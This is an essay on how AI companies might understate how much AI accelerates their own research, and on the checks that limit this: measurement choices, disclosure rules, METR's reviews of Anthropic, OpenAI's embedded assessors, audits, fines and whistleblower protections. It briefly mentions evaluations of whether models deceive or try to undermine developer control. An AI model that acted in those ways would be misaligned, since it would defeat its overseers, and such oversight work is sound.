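Applying the same threshold to every company does not by itself protect those that report honestly. Suppose two competitors both have a speed-up of 2.3. If one reports 2.3 and the other reports 1.95, which is below the threshold, only the honest company takes on the duties, and it is at the same disadvantage as under its own voluntary policy.

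One remedy is to impose the duties on every large developer as soon as any of them crosses the threshold. If $32 million of the $50 million cost is business lost to competitors, this reduces C to $18 million. The square root of 36/400 is 0.3, so the developer understates only up to a speed-up of 2.3 instead of 2.5. But a company that is far behind might then exaggerate its own speed-up to slow the leader down.

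The other remedy is to impose the same duties on every large developer, whatever it reports. C is then zero, so a developer saves nothing by understating. But companies with harmless models then bear the same burden as those with dangerous ones. Lawmakers will accept that for record-keeping, testing and security, but they are unlikely to accept it for a pause. A government that wants to reserve its heaviest measures for dangerous models has to rely on someone's finding that a model is dangerous. Anthropic's proposal has this problem too, since a government that can block a release can impose a much larger cost than $50 million.

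Also, a uniform national law would not bind competitors based abroad unless they sold their models in that country. Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence. Until they do, a developer that reports a high figure under strict national rules will still lose some ground to foreign competitors.

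## Checking the figures from outside the company

Outsiders can also make understatement harder, which raises k, the cost of understating a figure in the notch model. In the running example, if standard definitions and outside checks raised k from 400 to 1,600, the highest speed-up that the developer understates would fall from 2.5 to 2.25, which is 2 + √(100/1600). Outsiders can raise the chance of exposure too. If exposure would cost the developer $160 million, as before, understatement is no longer worthwhile once that chance passes about 31 per cent.

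### Measures that are hard to shade

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of AI research automation and its effects. They acknowledge that companies "could understate the degree of automation for fear of government intervention". About half of the measures mainly concern oversight, such as how many defects get into AI-written work or how often AI systems try to sabotage research. The table covers the seven that bear most directly on automation and speed. Chan and colleagues do not rank the measures by how easily a company could skew them, but the limits they describe give a fair idea of this.

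| Measure | Main room for shading | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff views on productivity | Wording, choice of respondents, follow-up questions | Very little, since the answers are opinions |
| AI's part in major decisions | Which decisions count, and how much credit staff give AI | A form that staff fill in when they approve each decision |
| Scores on research benchmarks | Tools, number of attempts, which results to publish | Repeat tests by outsiders |
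| Gains in computing efficiency | Choice of benchmark and of the older model to compare | Training records |
| Division of computing power | Whether a job counts as research | Job logs and bills |
| Computing's share of research spending | Whether a cost counts as research | Budget and tax records |
| Number of researchers | Who counts as a researcher | Payroll and public profiles |

Survey results are the easiest figures to distort. The survey on major decisions would ask whether AI proposed the options, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. Chan and colleagues think researchers may play down AI's part to protect their own reputations, so the survey could understate AI's role even if no manager wanted it to.

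Spending figures are much harder to distort. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on computing power for research and $2 billion on the rest of its research, so computing's share is 83 per cent. To report 75 per cent, it would have to reclassify $4 billion of computing as something other than research, and its budget and tax records would have to match.

The figures that are hardest to distort are poor measures of how fast research is moving. Computing's share of spending rises when training runs get bigger, whether or not research has sped up. The number of researchers may hold steady, or even grow, until AI takes over the last tasks that need people. The efficiency measure is more useful because it tracks progress directly, as the yearly drop in the computing power a developer needs to reach the same performance. But it can't show whether AI caused the gain, and a good estimate may require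 training extra models.

Chan and colleagues recommend using the measures together, which also raises the cost of shading, because a developer that hides a speed-up in one figure has to make the others agree with it. If three linked figures each cost as much to shade as the one in the example, k triples to 1,200 and the developer understates only up to 2.29.

They also suggest that governments collect sensitive measures in confidence and perhaps publish only industry totals. Publishing only totals protects trade secrets but also hides understatement by individual companies. If five developers had equal figures and one reported half its true value, the industry total would fall by only 10 per cent.

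### Publishing more, or telling officials more

IFP wants AI companies to disclose five categories of information. The most relevant here covers how each company automates its own research, including how often people review AI's work on each type of task, how far internal models are ahead of released ones, and how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed. IFP also wants each company to break down its progress by cause, such as larger training runs or better algorithms.

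Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires any of this. IFP doesn't want it required either, and would limit mandatory disclosure to risk management, incidents and the documents that describe how a model should behave. A company that wanted to understate its research acceleration could therefore leave out its most revealing numbers. Voluntary publication would still help if most companies took part, because readers would notice what was missing.

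IFP argues that commercial secrecy is manageable, since the leading companies probably know most of the general technical facts already. Anthropic evidently disagrees. When METR published its assessment of the company's research speed, Anthropic cut evidence that it thought could help other developers go faster. The two positions partly overlap, because IFP accepts that some recent breakthroughs should stay private, and the causes of a recent acceleration may be among them.

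CSET, the Georgetown centre that ran the 2025 workshop, suggests detailed reports for the government and general ones for the public. It warns that a strict legal duty could reduce what officials learn. Some workshop participants with government experience said companies were quite willing to share information informally, and a mandate might give company lawyers more control over it. CSET therefore also suggests softer methods, such as informal requests and invited testimony. These methods work best with companies that have nothing to hide, so they do little to raise k for companies that are hiding something.

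According to IFP, the AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill introduced in June 2026, would require companies to report an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. This would make it riskier to stay silent about such a model. It would also give companies a new threshold to stay under, because they could avoid a report by deciding that the acceleration was not material.

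### The terms of METR's reviews

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report shows what information an outside reviewer can get when the company agrees to share it. METR began on 6 March, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a private document containing an internal review of the report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the staff survey's questions, with details of the follow-ups. METR also used material from an earlier review, including answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had removed from a public document. METR found the flaws in the survey through this access.

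The two organisations had a mutual non-disclosure agreement, so Anthropic checked METR's text before publication. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, and METR could say if it had, but Anthropic removed nothing. Anthropic could also veto the entire review, because the process was still a pilot. METR said it wanted to get rid of such vetoes.

The veto was probably less powerful than it sounds, because Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that the review was under way. If no review had appeared, readers would have suspected the reason. A company can block a review with much less risk when the reviewer's work is secret.

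For the later assessment of research speed, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and this time it removed a lot. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say which conclusions depended on the missing evidence, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he said that explaining what drove the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

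The cuts are a bigger obstacle to persuading readers than to detecting understatement. METR's staff saw the evidence, and Anthropic could not stop them from publishing a higher figure than its own, but the public has to take METR's judgement largely on trust. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

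METR also could not change the official finding, because Anthropic decides whether its threshold for dramatic acceleration has been crossed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already, according to thezvi. McCandlish promised a company report on the question in the weeks after METR's report.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. So far, Anthropic's terms come much closer to that level of access than OpenAI's do.

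Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require METR to remove material in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute the removals without revealing the material.

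These terms should make it harder to distort a research figure. A team that works among the staff can come across estimates that the company considered and rejected, which a reviewer who is sent a package of documents may never see. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on similar risks. The ban on access to model architecture details leaves a gap, though. Better architectures may account for some of the faster progress, and it would be hard to judge AI's contribution to them without seeing them. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the need is strong enough.

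Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which works on biological threats, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR and three research organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning,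 which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

None of the four assessors will check how much AI speeds up OpenAI's research, and their access is narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved. It also said that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships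 with the assessors.

Apollo's publishing rules are better than its critics' complaints might suggest. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may ask it to cut confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

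### Audits under laws and agreements

Of the three state laws on frontier developers, only Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, which become yearly from 2028. An auditor checking whether a developer has followed its safety framework would examine the developer's research figures only if the framework relied on them. A company can avoid that by keeping its AI research threshold in a separate policy.

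California's AB 1405 provides for a public register of auditors. Like the approval criteria in SB 813, the register may help readers of a company's reports tell a competent auditor from a poor one. Neither measure requires auditors to examine research speed.

The companies that signed the voluntary White House accord promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI describing this as "independent assessments of our safety controls". An auditor of controls might check whether a company has a reliable procedure for estimating how much AI speeds up its research, including who can change the estimate, without checking whether the estimate is accurate.

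| Who checks | What they check | Are AI research figures included? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Probably, where they affect a risk finding |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Findings on chemical and biological weapons | No |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Model tests and safeguards | Apparently not |
| Apollo, Transluce, Goodfire and METR at OpenAI | Alignment, its tests, and monitoring | No |
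| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | Duties under the state law | Only if the company's framework relies on them |
| Auditors under the accord | Safety controls | Perhaps the procedure behind them |

### Penalties for a false figure

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they are following their own frameworks. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. Falsely claiming to be below a threshold in the framework could therefore be illegal, but a false claim about research speed alone probably would not be.

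The law also excuses statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. This would probably protect a company that chose the lowest of several defensible figures, unless a document showed that it meant to mislead. The fine is also small. If the chance of exposure is 20 per cent, a $1 million penalty adds $200,000 to the expected cost of understating the figure, against a saving of $50 million.

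The EU's penalties could change that calculation. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more, for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million. A 10 per cent chance of a fine that size has an expected cost of $60 million, which is more than the $50 million saved.

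The word "incomplete" matters here because it might cover a company that gave only its lowest figure. But the rule concerns information that a developer gives the authorities, and the EU does not ask for a research speed-up figure in its usual reports, so the Commission would first have to request it.

### Researchers who think a figure is too low

If 200 employees read Anthropic's full Risk Reports and each independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting a false figure, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 18 per cent. If legal protection raised each person's chance to 0.2 per cent, the combined chance would rise to 33 per cent, enough to make shading the figures unprofitable when exposure costs $160 million.

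Existing whistleblower protections do not fit this case well. SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. A safety researcher who saw the company lie about a threshold in its framework would probably qualify, but an engineer who measured a threefold speed-up and then saw the company report a twofold one in a blog post probably would not. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but only if they reasonably believe that a law has been broken.

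SB 53 protects employees' disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to act, but it does not list journalists or outside evaluators. If an OpenAI employee approaches Apollo without prior approval, Apollo has to involve the company before the conversation becomes substantive. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would be much more useful for checking the figures.

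OpenAI's recent history may also discourage researchers from speaking to an assessor. The company fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. According to thezvi, all three regard the November programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI may have had good grounds, but other researchers are likely to remember the case.

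CSET points out that most whistleblower laws cover illegal conduct but not worrying behaviour that is legal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from May 2025, would also cover security weaknesses and dangers to public safety. It would help a researcher who could explain why a hidden acceleration was dangerous, but not one who complained only that the company's figure was wrong.

### Lessons from financial auditing

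A company usually chooses and pays its own auditor, who may not want to lose a good client. Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for the energy company Enron than from auditing it, and approved accounts that concealed Enron's debts. US law now bars auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit.

AI evaluators face a version of this problem even when they refuse fees. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic's research speed, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analysing data. Goodfire has closer ties to OpenAI, the company it assesses. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thezvi thinks Goodfire's work there looks a lot like contract work. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their evaluators and can decline to renew an arrangement.

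Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank does not choose its examiners. IFP's proposal to station staff from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, inside AI companies would be closer to bank examination. But these officials may have less expertise than METR, and a president who prefers high or low figures could pressure them.

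Outside checks also leave room for judgement. A financial auditor normally accepts a company's estimate if it falls within a reasonable range, which may be narrow for bad debts. But METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied so widely with the method of analysis that an auditor who accepted any defensible method could approve almost any figure. Agreeing on the method before anyone knows the result would help more than adding another auditor afterwards.

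Evaluators may also lack the staff to examine every choice. METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. For the Hugging Face investigation, three researchers spent six days on site and had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they described as "significantly worse" than those of human researchers.

Financial auditors traditionally worry more about overstated profit than understated profit. Investors who buy shares at an inflated price may sue the auditor when the price falls, while those who sold for too little because profit was understated are less likely to find out or to sue. An auditor who applied this habit to AI research would look hardest at claims that AI had greatly sped it up, and might accept a low figure as prudent.

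METR and Apollo look for risks that a company has missed or played down, so they are better suited to catching understatement. However, they might accept high estimates too readily. METR guarded against this by publishing reasons why its own figure could be too high. The Illinois audits may go to firms with an accounting background, and the audit instructions would then need to state that a figure can be wrong because it is too low.
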